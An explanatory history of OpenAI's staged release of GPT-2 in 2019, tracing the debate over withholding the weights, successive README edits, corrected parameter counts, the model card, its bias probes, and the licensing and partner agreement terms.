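# OpenAI's GPT-2 GitHub README and the Staged Release of the Model's Weights in 2019

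## GPT-2 and the February 2019 decision to withhold it

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes but released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released the other three in May, August and November that year. Over those nine months it also kept a page on GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish their work, and updated the page with each release.

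In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called the company's nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading to OpenAI's later practice of releasing successively stronger systems and learning from how people use them.

### What OpenAI had built

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that accompanied the announcement, treat the probability of a passage as a product, with one factor for each word given all the words before it:

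p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

During training, the program processes real text and adjusts its internal numbers so that the word that actually comes next gets a higher probability. To generate text, the model calculates probabilities for the next word, and the software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process without checking whether the sentences are true. The units it predicts are often fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257.

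OpenAI built GPT-2's training text, which it named WebText, from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. It kept only links that had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. After OpenAI removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, WebText contained slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

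The four versions differ mainly in their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. They have 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters, and are called 124M, 355M, 774M and 1.5B. In February OpenAI listed the first three as 117M, 345M and 762M, which it later attributed to an error in its original counts. The paper uses the name "GPT-2" only for the largest model, although the name now covers all four. This explains why OpenAI wrote in the announcement "we are not releasing the trained model" and, in the next sentence, that it was releasing a much smaller one. 1.5B beat the best earlier results on seven of eight standard word-prediction datasets without being trained on any of them.

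### Weights and repositories

Training a model produces a file of learned numbers, called its weights. Anyone with this file and a short program to read it can run the model on their own computer without asking permission. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon product reviews and could then generate new reviews for a chosen star rating and product category.

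A company that keeps a model's weights private and lets people use the model over the internet can block a customer or add a filter, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), written for two later models with public weights, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain such a model to get around its refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies other people have made. A laboratory can therefore reverse a decision to withhold weights, but not a decision to release them.

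OpenAI published its GPT-2 material in a GitHub repository. GitHub's *About repositories* explains that a repository holds a project's files and each file's revision history, and that anyone can download a public repository in full, including old versions. Each recorded change is called a commit. According to GitHub's glossary, a commit has a unique identifying code, a record of who made the change and when, and usually a brief message describing it. In the README, which appears on the repository's front page, the owners explain what the project is and what others can do with it. If an owner rewrites the README, the old wording normally stays in the history with a date. Owners can overwrite that history, but they can't change copies that other people have already downloaded.

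The software index ecosyste.ms dates the creation of the openai/gpt-2 repository to 11 February 2019, three days before the announcement. The repository is only about 4 megabytes because it does not contain the model's weights, which users download with a short script.

### The announcement of 14 February

Seven members of OpenAI's staff signed the announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). They named four ways in which people might abuse a model of this kind:

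- writing misleading news articles;
- impersonating others online;
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media;
- automating spam and phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

Their underlying concern was that a machine that writes passable prose on demand would make each message in a harassment or disinformation campaign much cheaper. Political groups already ran such campaigns with fake accounts and paid teams.

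The evidence behind these fears was thin. OpenAI reported no case of misuse and no test of whether the model's text deceived readers. It had the Amazon review generator, a set of samples that the staff admitted picking by hand, and an estimate that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The staff also listed faults in the model's writing, including repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

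OpenAI divided the material as follows.

| Item | February 2019 | What it gives an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Published | The design of the model and the recipe for the training text |
| Sampling code | Published | A way to generate text from a finished model |
| Weights of 124M | Published | The smallest model, to run or fine-tune |
| Samples written by 1.5B | Published | A view of the largest model's quality without access to it |
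| Weights of 355M, 774M and 1.5B | Withheld | The stronger models, to run or fine-tune |
| Training code | Withheld | A shortcut to repeating the training |
| WebText | Withheld | The training text, without the work of collecting it |

To justify the restriction, the staff cited the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from the previous year. They quoted its prediction that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The prediction qualifies OpenAI's commitment to providing "public goods". The first half of the sentence, which the staff left out, is "today this includes publishing most of our AI research". Although the Charter shows that OpenAI had foreseen such a decision, it gives no test for when research is too risky to publish, so it could not establish that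 GPT-2 was the right place to begin.

OpenAI described the decision and its public discussion of it as an experiment, and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". But it said that AI researchers would eventually have to settle norms for publication, as biologists and computer security specialists had been trying to do for years, and that GPT-2 could serve as a case study.

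OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that other researchers had "the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results", a concession that shaped the later argument. It withheld the weights anyway so that fewer organisations would have such a model at first and the AI community would have more time to discuss the consequences. By those aims, the policy could succeed even if somebody built a copy, provided that the copy came late enough and people used the extra time.

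OpenAI set no date for releasing anything more and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. It introduced the phrase "staged release", by which the episode is now known, in a May 2019 update that it added to the same page as the February text.

### The argument at the time

Many specialists in language processing reacted badly. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai who had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models, summarised their complaints the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). They saw GPT-2 as an enlarged version of a model that OpenAI had published months earlier, and they suspected the company of using secrecy to attract press attention. Howard thought the first complaint overlooked the importance of showing that something can be done, which is often the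 hardest step in developing a technology, and he noted that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He also set out to make the case for OpenAI's decision, which he felt nobody had yet done carefully.

Howard first estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. A server with eight processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. He doubled this to allow for trial and error. A patient group could instead buy eight processors for around $20,000 and train the model over ten months. These figures were guesses. Howard also wrote that OpenAI had made its code available, but it had published only the code for generating text, so replicating the model would take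 more work than he implied. He concluded that a government trying to sway a foreign election could afford its own GPT-2, while a small organisation trying to detect the resulting propaganda could not. That conclusion did not depend on the exact sum, as long as it was near $100,000.

Howard saw this as the main objection to withholding the model. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify and counter disinformation, which he expected to work best with many people taking part. He also thought that people without access would not really understand what the model could and could not do. But he compared the decision to the practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details. An attack that comes without such warning is called a "zero-day", and Howard was reluctant to endorse a norm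 of releasing zero-day threats in AI. He expected that others would need at least a couple of months to copy the model, and he considered that delay a benefit. He remained undecided about withholding it ("Frankly, I don't know").

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford University, argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, so society has to restrict access. A forged photograph loses most of its power to deceive once everyone knows that forgery is easy, and Zhang argued that this was why Photoshop had done so little damage in thirty years. He wanted the public to become just as familiar with machine-written text. He also thought the danger was overstated, judging that none of the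 published samples was good enough for a malicious user to use directly. In OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about unicorns in the Andes, the animals' "distinctive horn" becomes four horns a sentence later.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in the same online magazine, The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried mainly about astroturfing, or faked grassroots support. During the US net neutrality dispute, somebody had flooded the federal regulator with fake comments, but their near-identical wording exposed the scheme. Human writers can vary the wording, but they are slow and expensive. GPT-2 could supply endless varied comments at once, on any side of any issue. The faults Zhang had found in the unicorn story mattered little for this purpose, because a comment under a news article is only a sentence or two long. Zelikman added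 that fake news had never needed to be coherent to spread.

Zelikman also rejected the comparison with Photoshop, because people mostly use pictures to support what somebody has written or said, while they pass on nearly everything they know in words. General suspicion of written text would therefore do far more harm than suspicion of photographs. He described several ways a forewarned public might adapt. Websites could verify every user's identity, which would end anonymity. Readers could trust only people they knew, which would reinforce existing echo chambers. Writers could post at greater length, until models could do the same. Zelikman's argument is the best reply in the February debate to Zhang's remedy of public awareness, which assumes that people can become sceptical without much harm.

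Zelikman acknowledged a gap in his own case. He expected a copy of the model to appear online within a few months (outside researchers did build one before the year ended), and he saw that the corporations and governments with the most to gain from the model could also make their own. Howard's objection was very similar. If both were right, withholding the weights mainly restrained people without much money, including spammers and petty harassers but also students and newspapers hoping to build a detector. It therefore addressed OpenAI's fear of spam and phishing better than its fear of organised political disinformation. In February, nobody had measured whether the spammers and harassers or the students and newspapers would have made more use of the model.

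Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less about timing than the titles of their essays suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a specific release date if it believed GPT-2 was one. Zelikman wanted OpenAI to give the model to some non-profit institutions under contract for defined research. He said he would probably have favoured a fixed delay too if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem within any given period, but he thought an open-ended refusal put more pressure on them to act.

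## How the README reported each release

OpenAI did not set the release date that Zhang had asked for. To find out which versions of GPT-2 they could download, people had to check a short statement in the README. OpenAI rewrote the statement in May and August 2019 as it released new models. In November, when it released the last one, it removed the list of models.

The months of the four releases come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release by Irene Solaiman and colleagues. The report's dates are more reliable than those in the follow-up post that OpenAI published after six months. The timeline in that post, as it now appears on the company's website, is a month early. It puts the first three releases in January, April and July, although the post's first sentence puts the first two in February and May.

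Older versions of the README remain available in copies of the repository. Some forks, which are copies made by GitHub users, still have the README as it was when they were created. DAGsHub, another site that hosts such projects, has a mirror of OpenAI's repository with several old versions under their commit codes. The DAGsHub copies omit the README's bulleted lists, so a gap in one doesn't mean that OpenAI left the space empty.

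| README version | Models available | Largest available model, as a share of 1.5B's parameters | Opening words | Posts linked for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February/March 2019 (commit ed0dedc) | 124M | About 8% | "Code and samples" | The February announcement |
| May 2019 (commit b5ef71a) | 124M, 355M | About 23% | "Code and samples", soon cut to "Code" | The same page, with an update added |
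| August 2019 (commit f35fa1d) | 124M, 355M, 774M | About 50% | "Code" | The announcement and the six-month post |
| November 2019 | All four | 100% | "Code and models" | The announcement, the six-month post and a final post |

### One small model

In the earliest of the copied versions, commit ed0dedc on DAGsHub, OpenAI wrote, "For now, we have only released a smaller (117M parameter) version of GPT-2," and then linked to the February announcement. Further down, it introduced a folder of sample texts by saying it had "not yet released GPT-2 itself", and near the end it wrote, "We are still considering release of the larger models."

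In the key sentence of the announcement, by contrast, OpenAI first gave its reason, "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and followed it with a flat refusal. The README's status lines give no reason, and the words "for now", "not yet" and "still" leave more room for a later release. A programmer who found the project on GitHub and didn't follow the link could easily have thought that the larger models were late, when OpenAI was holding them back. Neither text was false, since OpenAI had never ruled out releasing them later.

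The text in ed0dedc is not from launch day, so OpenAI may have chosen the softer wording after the criticism had started. In ed0dedc, users download the model with a Python script, but in the first days the repository had a shell script instead, which some Windows users could not run. People were also asking OpenAI for the full model by then, and within a day of the announcement a user had opened a discussion in the repository titled "Release The Full Model!"

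In a later commit, 953530f, OpenAI left the status sentence unchanged and added a section on usage. There OpenAI presented the repository as a starting point for experiments with "GPT-2-117M". It conceded that this model was less proficient than "GPT-2-1.5B" but argued that it was still useful for a wide range of research and applications that could also apply to larger models. The new section made the small model sound less like a poor substitute for the large one. Its model names also avoided the ambiguity of "GPT-2" in ed0dedc, where OpenAI offered a smaller version of GPT-2 but described "GPT-2 itself" as unreleased.

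### Two more models, and an "Archive" label

In May, in commit b5ef71a, OpenAI reported that it had released "small (117M parameter) and medium (345M parameter) versions". It added that it had not released the larger models but had published a dataset "for researchers to study their behaviors". According to OpenAI's update to the February announcement, the dataset contained text from all four sizes, with about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and sampling settings. Outsiders could therefore study many samples from the two withheld models without being able to run them. The dataset also included part of WebText, none of which OpenAI had released in February.

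OpenAI announced in the update that it had begun sharing the 774M and 1.5B models privately with partners in the AI and security communities, but the README's status lines left this out. Although it was accurate to call the larger models unreleased, someone who read only the README would have assumed that nobody outside the company had them.

OpenAI had edited the top of the page without checking the rest. The May version opens with two released "versions of GPT-2", but further down it still has the February remark that OpenAI had "not yet released GPT-2 itself". By the next copied version, from between the May and August releases, OpenAI had removed the whole passage about sample texts, including that remark. OpenAI also shortened the opening line from "Code and samples" to "Code" to match. From then on the README used "GPT-2" for the whole family of models.

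The August version, f35fa1d, has the most complete list of releases in the series. OpenAI listed small, medium and large versions, "with only the full model as of yet unreleased". For the first time, users could tell from the status sentence how much was left to release, but not how the released versions compared in size with the full model. They could find that in the press. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the new release as half the size of the full model, after earlier ones of 8% and roughly a quarter. These fractions compare parameter counts and don't measure how well the models write.

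"As of yet" suggests that OpenAI would release the last model later. OpenAI was more guarded in the six-month post. Its "current plan" was to release the model in a few months, but it thought a partner's findings or malicious use of 774M could plausibly change this. The README now linked to the post but didn't include this condition.

The same version has a new first line: "Status: Archive (code is provided as-is, no updates expected)". It appears directly above a list of models missing only 1.5B, which OpenAI then planned to publish within months. The words in brackets refer to code, so OpenAI probably meant only that it would no longer maintain the scripts. But someone waiting for 1.5B could reasonably have read the line to mean that OpenAI would release nothing more.

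The label was wrong as a forecast, even about the files. The front page of OpenAI's *gpt-2* repository lists three entries last changed on 5 November 2019 and others last changed later that month, in January and December 2020, and in January 2024.

### Three links and no list

The technology news site Synced (2019) reported the release of the 1.5B model on 5 November. It noted that within an hour the engineer Adam King had updated Talk to Transformer, a website that let visitors generate text with GPT-2, and invited "those who like to live dangerously" to try the full model.

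When OpenAI released the 1.5B model, it changed the README's opening words to "Code and models". It also replaced the inventory of models with a sentence that begins "You can read about GPT-2 and its staged release" and links to the announcement, the six-month post and a final post. Regular visitors would have understood that the last model was out, but newcomers could no longer learn from the README how many versions existed or how large they were. They would have had to open the final post to find a plain statement that 1.5B was available.

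OpenAI also left in the sentence "We are still considering release of the larger models", which had been in the README, unchanged, since at least ed0dedc. In February it was an important statement of policy, covering three unreleased models. By August only one was unreleased, so the plural was out of date. After 5 November no larger models were left to release, but the sentence stayed under the heading "Future work". It was still in the text that the index ecosyste.ms copied from OpenAI's *gpt-2* (2019) in April 2025, more than five years later.

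The sentence under "Future work" probably stayed because nobody looked at the bottom of the page. OpenAI wrote it about GPT-2 and kept it word for word, though it could be read as referring to a later family of models. It could also mislead readers about GPT-2. On 11 November, six days after the release, a user asked in the repository whether the full model would ever come out. We don't know whether that user had seen the sentence, but anyone who checked it would have found apparent confirmation that the model was still unreleased.

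Someone updated a link in the README long afterwards but left the old sentence unchanged. A copy in FRDCSA's *gpt-2* entry links to the February announcement at OpenAI's former blog address, while the 2025 text links to OpenAI's research pages. A contributor proposed a working link on 26 January 2024, which is also the latest date in the repository's file list.

Each GitHub repository has a Releases section, where the owner can publish versions of the project with notes on what is new. In OpenAI's repository this section reads "No releases published", so OpenAI did not use it for any of the four GPT-2 releases. OpenAI's edits to the README, with the commits that record them, were the nearest thing the repository had to release notes.

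This worked well enough for people who visited at the time. Later readers have to compare old versions to recover the sequence, because each edit replaced the one before and the current README contains no dates. The README's old versions are at least separate, unlike those of the announcement, which includes the May update but still has the date 14 February at the top.

### The corrected parameter counts

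OpenAI corrected its parameter counts in the August README, though the models themselves had not changed. It put an asterisk after "GPT-2" in the status sentence and admitted the error in a note.

| Original count | Corrected count | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 7 million |
| 345M | 355M | 10 million |
| 762M | 774M | 12 million |
| 1542M | 1558M | 16 million |

The note does not explain how the error happened, but the differences suggest a cause. A language model stores a row of numbers for every unit in its vocabulary. The rows have 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600 numbers in the four versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest. OpenAI's previous model had about 9,800 fewer units in its vocabulary. Multiplying 9,800 by each row length gives about 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15.7 million, which is close to the four differences. It looks as if somebody counted GPT-2's parameters using the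 old vocabulary.

The mistake made no practical difference to the policy, since the February model had about 8% of the full model's parameters by either set of figures. But it made the labels confusing, and people used them as names. In the early README, OpenAI had told users to type "117M" in the command that downloaded the model. The note in the August version covered "117M" and "345M" but not "762M", the label OpenAI had used in May when it announced that it was sharing the next model with partners. That label is still in the May update.

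Users outside OpenAI soon mixed old and new size labels. *GPT-2 language model size issues, importing neural networks*, a question on a forum for users of Wolfram's software, gave the three released sizes as 117M, 335M and 774M. The first is an old label, the last is a corrected one, and the middle one is a mistake that matches neither set. On 14 November 2019 another user listed the conflicting names in OpenAI's repository and asked the company to put the correct ones in the README or the download script. In 2021 a third user reported that the largest model would download only under the name "1558M", although OpenAI generally called it 1.5B. Later catalogues mostly agree on the size of the smallest version, which Azure AI's *gpt2* entry lists as 124 million parameters.

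When OpenAI deleted the list of released models from its README in November, it also removed the corrected parameter counts for the small and medium models. The note about the error stayed, still beginning with an asterisk that no longer matched one in the text. Readers can learn from it that 117M and 345M are wrong, but they have to look elsewhere for the correct counts.

### When the policy got its name

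The published record suggests that OpenAI adopted staged release as a plan only after it had first released GPT-2. In February, OpenAI explained its decision under the heading "Release strategy" without mentioning stages or a next model. In the May update, it presented staged release as one of two "mechanisms" that it was now implementing. The other was partnership-based sharing, in which chosen organisations received models that the public could not download.

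OpenAI defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The intervals were meant to give people time to assess the models' properties, discuss what they meant for society, and evaluate the effects of each release before the next. OpenAI called the May model "the next step", which retroactively made the February release the first step.

MIT Technology Review wrote that in May OpenAI had "revised its stance" on withholding the model. OpenAI took longer to settle on how to describe the releases. The first sentence of its six-month post referred to the "release" of the small model in February and the "staged release" of the medium one in May, as if only the second were part of the policy. The August README linked to material about "release decisions". The README first used the phrase "staged release" in November, when the release was complete.

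OpenAI explained in the final post that other groups had released larger language models since August, but that it had kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the AI community "a test case of a full staged release process". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Solaiman and colleagues, also describes the February decision in hindsight as part of a staged release.

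OpenAI's staff may have had a staged release in mind from the beginning. The words "for now" in the early README and the promise to revisit the strategy after six months both fit that reading. But the staff also wrote that they were "still considering" the larger models, which is an odd way to describe a plan to release them. The word "original" fairly describes the policy in May, but applying it to February credits OpenAI with a commitment it had not made publicly. For anyone using GPT-2 as a model for later releases, the first three months are better understood as a refusal that OpenAI then reconsidered.

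The name also raised expectations about timing. On 31 May a user complained in the repository that OpenAI had no schedule and released models whenever it judged the moment right. The user argued that if the purpose of releasing in stages was to let others prepare, the public needed at least a rough idea of when the next stage would come. Partnerships did not solve this, since they helped only the partners. OpenAI had by then promised a fuller analysis at the six-month mark and said it hoped to publish larger models "in a timely manner". It gave no more specific timing until August, when it wrote that 1.5B would probably follow in a few months.

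## The cautions and legal terms that came with the weights

In commit ed0dedc, the README had one warning, in a box above the instructions for generating text: "Samples are unfiltered and may contain offensive content." OpenAI's Jeff Wu, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, added fuller advice in the next commit, 953530f, titled *update readme with usage caveats and calls for research*. He put a list headed "Some caveats" near the top of the page, followed by an invitation headed "Work with us".

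One of the caveats links to a Twitter post from 1 March 2019, a date encoded in the post's ID number. People had therefore been downloading the 124M model for at least two weeks before OpenAI published the caveats on the same page.

### Three caveats and a request

OpenAI first cautioned that it did not understand the model's robustness or worst-case behaviour well. Robustness is how well a model performs on unusual input, and worst-case behaviour is the most harmful thing it might write. The scores in the GPT-2 paper are averages over large sets of text, so a user can learn little about either from them. Wu advised people to test the model for their own purpose, especially if they hadn't fine-tuned it or if somebody's safety depended on it.

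The second caveat was that many pages in WebText contain biases and factual errors, so a model trained to imitate those pages was likely to be biased and inaccurate too.

In the third caveat, Wu recommended "clearly labeling samples as synthetic before wide dissemination" so that readers would not mistake them for human writing. Wu explained that the models' mistakes are often subtle and take more than a quick read to notice. OpenAI was conceding that even text from 124M, the version it considered safe to release, might fool a casual reader.

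All three caveats were addressed to people who meant well; a spammer, for example, would have no reason to follow the advice on labelling. Deliberate misuse came up only under "Work with us", where Wu gave an email address and asked to hear from anyone studying malicious uses and defences against them, such as ways to detect machine-written text. Wu also asked to hear from anyone studying how much bias and other problematic content the models had absorbed, and what could reduce it. These were the main questions on which OpenAI's release decisions would depend.

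In the commit message, Wu wrote that *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, had partly and loosely inspired the new text. Mitchell's group had proposed that developers publish a model card with each model, a short document describing the model, its intended uses, what it should not be used for and its known faults. Wu suggested that a usage section could be good practice for any open-source research project with potentially broad applications.

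After that, OpenAI changed only the model's name in the caveats, replacing "GPT-2-117M" with "GPT-2" or "GPT-2 models" in the final README. The same three warnings now covered a model with about twelve times as many parameters. They were still true in November, but they included nothing OpenAI had learned from nine months of research, which it put in a separate file.

### The model card

OpenAI added that file, a model card of its own, in August 2019 and linked to it from the README. It revised the card in November, in commit d98291d. Hugging Face's *GPT-2 XL*, a page about 1.5B on a site where people share models, reproduces much of the text. According to the card, the main intended users were AI researchers and practitioners, who would study how large language models behave and where they fail. OpenAI also expected some secondary uses:

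- help with grammar, and automatic completion of prose or computer code;
- fiction, poetry and other creative writing;
- games, chatbots and "amusing generations".

In its *GPT-2 model card* (2019), OpenAI said it did not support any use that required the generated text to be true, because GPT-2 does not distinguish fact from fiction. It also recommended against building GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the builders first studied the biases relevant to their purpose.

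Both limits are hard to reconcile with other things OpenAI published. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* lists a system that answers medical questions among GPT-2's beneficial applications, though its answers have to be true. A footnote adds that the system's author meant it as a proof of concept. The card lists chatbots among the likely uses, and because chatbots interact with people, anyone building one needed to do the bias study first. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that there was no standard way to measure bias in a language model, so it was asking hobbyists and small companies for a study that specialists had not yet worked out how to do.

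In the November revision, OpenAI corrected the model's date from "Spring 2019", which was later than its announcement of the model, to February 2019, and identified 1.5B as the fourth and largest version. It also summarized its research on detecting GPT-2's text, including a detector with about 95% accuracy, and warned that no single method would be enough. Finally, it added a sentence about bias. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between 774M and 1.5B in its tests for gender, racial and religious bias, and inferred that users should treat all versions of GPT-2 with similar caution.

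### What the bias probes measured

That sentence was based on tests that OpenAI called bias probes. In a bias probe, a researcher gives a model a piece of text to see what kinds of continuation it tends to produce. OpenAI's staff collected at least 100 continuations for each prompt, read them and sorted them into categories, such as male, female and genderless. They then compared the counts for 774M and 1.5B in each category.

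| Subject of the prompt | What the models tended to write |
|---|---|
| A criminal | A man, in crimes ranging from shootings to computer crime |
| A victim | Slightly more often a man; men were shot, beaten or stabbed, while women more often suffered sexual or domestic abuse |
| A police suspect | Somebody "white" or "black", rather than of another race |
| God | Christian text, with some references to philosophers and video games |
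| A sentence in Bangla about eating bananas | English, or a mixture of English and meaningless characters |

The Bangla prompt was the exception to the finding of no difference between the two models. The 1.5B model produced text in Bangla or related languages more often than the 774M model did, although much of its Bangla was still strings of characters that didn't form words. OpenAI had removed documents that were less than half English from the training text, so neither model was trained on much Bangla.

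OpenAI suggested that some of the patterns might reflect the real world. It noted that 73% of people arrested in the United States in 2017 were male, and that Black people made up 27% of arrests but 13% of the population. These figures don't show where the model's patterns came from, because a model learns from what people write about crime, and newspapers cover some arrests more than others. To find out whether GPT-2 copied an existing skew or exaggerated it, OpenAI would have had to count the same categories in WebText. It did publish a list of the 1,000 web domains that contributed most to WebText, which gave outsiders a start on that work.

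The samples were also too small to support the conclusion in the model card. Suppose that 774M describes a criminal as male in about half of 100 continuations. The standard error of the difference between two such samples is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.07

By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant only if it is about twice that size, or 14 percentage points. If 1.5B had really been ten points more biased than 774M, a test with 100 continuations from each would have missed the difference more often than not. "No significant difference" means that OpenAI had not detected one, which is weaker than evidence that the models were alike.

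OpenAI also drew a conclusion about "all versions" after comparing only the two largest, so the probes could not show whether 124M and 355M had the same biases. They also could not show much about other wordings. OpenAI warned that the result for suspects might change if the prompt used "lawbreaker" or "criminal" instead. The counts also might not apply to a version of GPT-2 that a company had fine-tuned on its own customer messages.

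OpenAI acknowledged in its final post that the probes were "not comprehensive". In the release report, it called the work preliminary and said that no researcher was free of bias. The model card, which Hugging Face copied, has none of these qualifications next to its statistical claim. The claim is still reasonable as practical advice, because it tells people not to assume that a different size of GPT-2 is free of bias. The probes are best read as examples of bias that OpenAI found without much effort, rather than as a measure of how much there was.

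### A licence without conditions on use

The caveats and the model card were advice. A licence would set out what users could legally do with GPT-2, but at first there wasn't one. On 14 February, the day of the announcement, the GitHub user cuuupid (2019), in *License*, asked in the repository whether OpenAI planned to use the MIT licence, a short, standard text that lets anyone use, copy, alter and sell software, provided they keep the copyright notice. It also disclaims any liability by the developer.

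Four days later cuuupid asked about an "ethical" licence, which would restrict harmful uses instead of commercial ones. cuuupid accepted that this would do little to stop people already acting illegitimately, but thought a legal obstacle might discourage malicious use by businesses.

OpenAI replied that it had added the MIT licence. It had considered ethical licences but rejected them "since we wouldn't be able to effectively enforce it (i.e. sue people)". It mentioned a precedent, the licence of JSON, a widely used data format. That licence requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", but OpenAI doubted that the clause had any practical effect.

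This was a sound answer for the dangers OpenAI had described in February. People who run phishing schemes already break the law and hide their identities to avoid prosecution, so copyright terms would do little to deter them. The answer is weaker for the businesses cuuupid had in mind. Companies can be identified and sued, and their lawyers read licences, so many would obey a clear prohibition without a lawsuit. OpenAI could, for instance, have forbidden people to publish GPT-2's text as human writing, which would have given its third caveat some legal force, at least among users who cared about complying.

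OpenAI did restrict use in a public licence the following year. Its *Noncommercial Use License* (2020) covers Jukebox, a program that generates music. An anonymous Jukebox user would have been as hard to find and sue as an anonymous GPT-2 user, so difficulty of enforcement did not always stop OpenAI from restricting use.

The MIT licence also covered the largest model, 1.5B. On 5 November 2019, the day OpenAI released it, a user asked whether its weights had the same licence as the rest of the repository, and OpenAI answered "yes". OpenAI had withheld the model for nine months as too open to abuse, but the licence put no legal restriction on its use beyond the general law. OpenAI had explained why it thought the danger was smaller than it had feared, but it had not changed its terms to address any remaining danger.

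OpenAI later replaced the MIT licence with one that the README calls "Modified MIT". The repository's file list suggests this happened on 4 January 2020, the date shown where the licence file would fall alphabetically. On 19 December 2019, a user had asked in the licence discussion whether people could use GPT-2 commercially, for instance to write books. The user had seen a legal agreement on OpenAI's website that seemed to contradict the MIT licence, but got no reply there.

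OpenAI's *Modified MIT License* (2021), which covers a component of the image generator DALL-E, begins with two sentences that the ordinary MIT text lacks. In them, OpenAI disclaims ownership of what people create with the software and asks that they use the model "responsibly and clearly indicate that it was used". The Jukebox licence has almost the same opening. If OpenAI modified GPT-2's licence in the same way, it moved the README's advice on labelling into a legal document without making it compulsory. The request in the DALL-E licence begins with "We only ask", and the conditions that users must meet come later and concern only the copyright notice.

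### The agreement with partners

The legal agreement that had confused the user in December was meant for research groups. While the larger models were still unreleased, OpenAI shared them with four partners: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies that researches terrorism and extremism. Some signed the agreement and received the model itself, some generated text through a secure interface, and some may have done both. OpenAI published a summary of the agreement in the release report so that other laboratories could adapt it.

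| | Public, under the MIT licence | Partners, under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any, including commercial | Internal research on language processing, within a list of approved uses for each partner |
| Giving the model to others | Permitted, with the copyright notice | Not permitted |
| Publishing altered versions | Permitted | Only with OpenAI's prior permission |
| Reporting to OpenAI | None | An update every four weeks and a written report at the end |
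| Publishing research | No restriction | Manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before submission, then written approval |
| Liability | OpenAI disclaims it | OpenAI's is heavily limited; the partner's is unlimited |
| Duration | No end date | Until the evaluation period ends, or sooner after 30 days' notice |

Unlimited liability is a severe term for a university. If a partner's copy had leaked, OpenAI could have sought damages with no upper limit, so the partner had a strong reason to guard the file. The concern, according to the release report, is that each additional partner makes it more likely that a hack or leak will make a model public before its developer is ready. The difficulty OpenAI had raised about ethical licences did not arise here, because it knew which party to sue if the terms were broken.

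The term on publishing research is harder to defend. OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds, so in principle it could not suppress a result merely because it was embarrassing. But the partners were studying whether GPT-2 was dangerous, so nearly any important finding would have had some bearing on safety. The summary mentions nobody outside OpenAI who could settle a disagreement. There is no sign that OpenAI ever blocked a paper, but readers of the partners' results still have to take into account that OpenAI had a right to review them first.

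The process was also slow. OpenAI described "extensive negotiation" with prospective partners and concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone. It suggested that developers might instead vet a research group once and give it access to several models on the same terms. OpenAI nonetheless wrote in August that partnerships combined with staged release were likely to be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI".

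Only the cautions in OpenAI's partner agreement for GPT-2 were binding. They applied to researchers whom OpenAI had chosen because it trusted them, and they mattered mainly until 5 November, when OpenAI released the 1.5B model to everyone. A member of the public could ignore the README's caveats, build a product that the model card advised against and publish its output unlabelled without breaching the MIT licence. The advice could still influence people who wanted to act responsibly. Hugging Face, for example, repeated the card's unsupported uses on its own page and added a short program that visitors could run to see which jobs the model associated with men and with women. Hugging Face did this voluntarily, since the licence did not require anyone to pass the model card on.

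### The same problem in 2025

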